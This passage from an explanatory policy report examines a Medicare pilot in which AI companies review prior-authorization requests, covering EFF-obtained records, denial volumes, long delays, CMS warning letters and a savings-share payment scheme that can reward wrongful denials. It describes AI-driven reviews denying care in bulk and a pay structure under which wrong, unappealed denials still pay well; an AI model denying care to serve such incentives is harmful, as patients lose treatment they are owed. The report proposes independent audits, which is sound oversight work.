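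Much of what the public knows comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The group released about 1,000 pages of records in September 2026. Another 800 followed in October, according to *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026). The published accounts of these records answer some questions but not the most important ones.

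| Question | Published answer |
|---|---|
| How many requests did the companies deny? | Two companies denied more than 20,000 in the first three months; one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved |
| How long did decisions take? | Many took longer than the three-day limit; one request waited 83 days |
| What share of denials were wrong? | None |
| What share of approvals were wrong? | None |
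| How often did clinicians overrule the AI? | None |

Virtix's denial rate does not show that its decisions were wrong, because CMS chose procedures that it considers prone to waste. But in March CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions", as Hanson (2026) reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*. CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies in the first three months.

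Independent measurement is more important because of how CMS pays the companies. According to GAO, Medicare pays its ordinary contractors the cost of their reviews, but the WISeR companies receive a share of the savings. A company loses its payment for a denial if the patient wins an appeal, and a low quality score cuts its pay by only 5 to 10 per cent. Suppose a company correctly denies 10,000 requests and wrongly denies another 1,500 that nobody appeals, and each denial saves the same amount. Even after a 10 per cent cut, the company would earn as much as it would for 10,350 correct denials at full pay.

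The pilot also had an example of a safe fallback. Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, told CMS before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. This costs Medicare money but does not deny anyone care.

Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). CMS could answer the main question, what share of denials is wrong, to within about 6 percentage points by giving independent clinicians a random sample of 300 denials and 300 approvals from each company, without showing them the original decisions. The law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and opponents may use the next one to end the pilot. If they succeed, CMS could still draw the sample from this year's files and find out which patients are owed a new decision.
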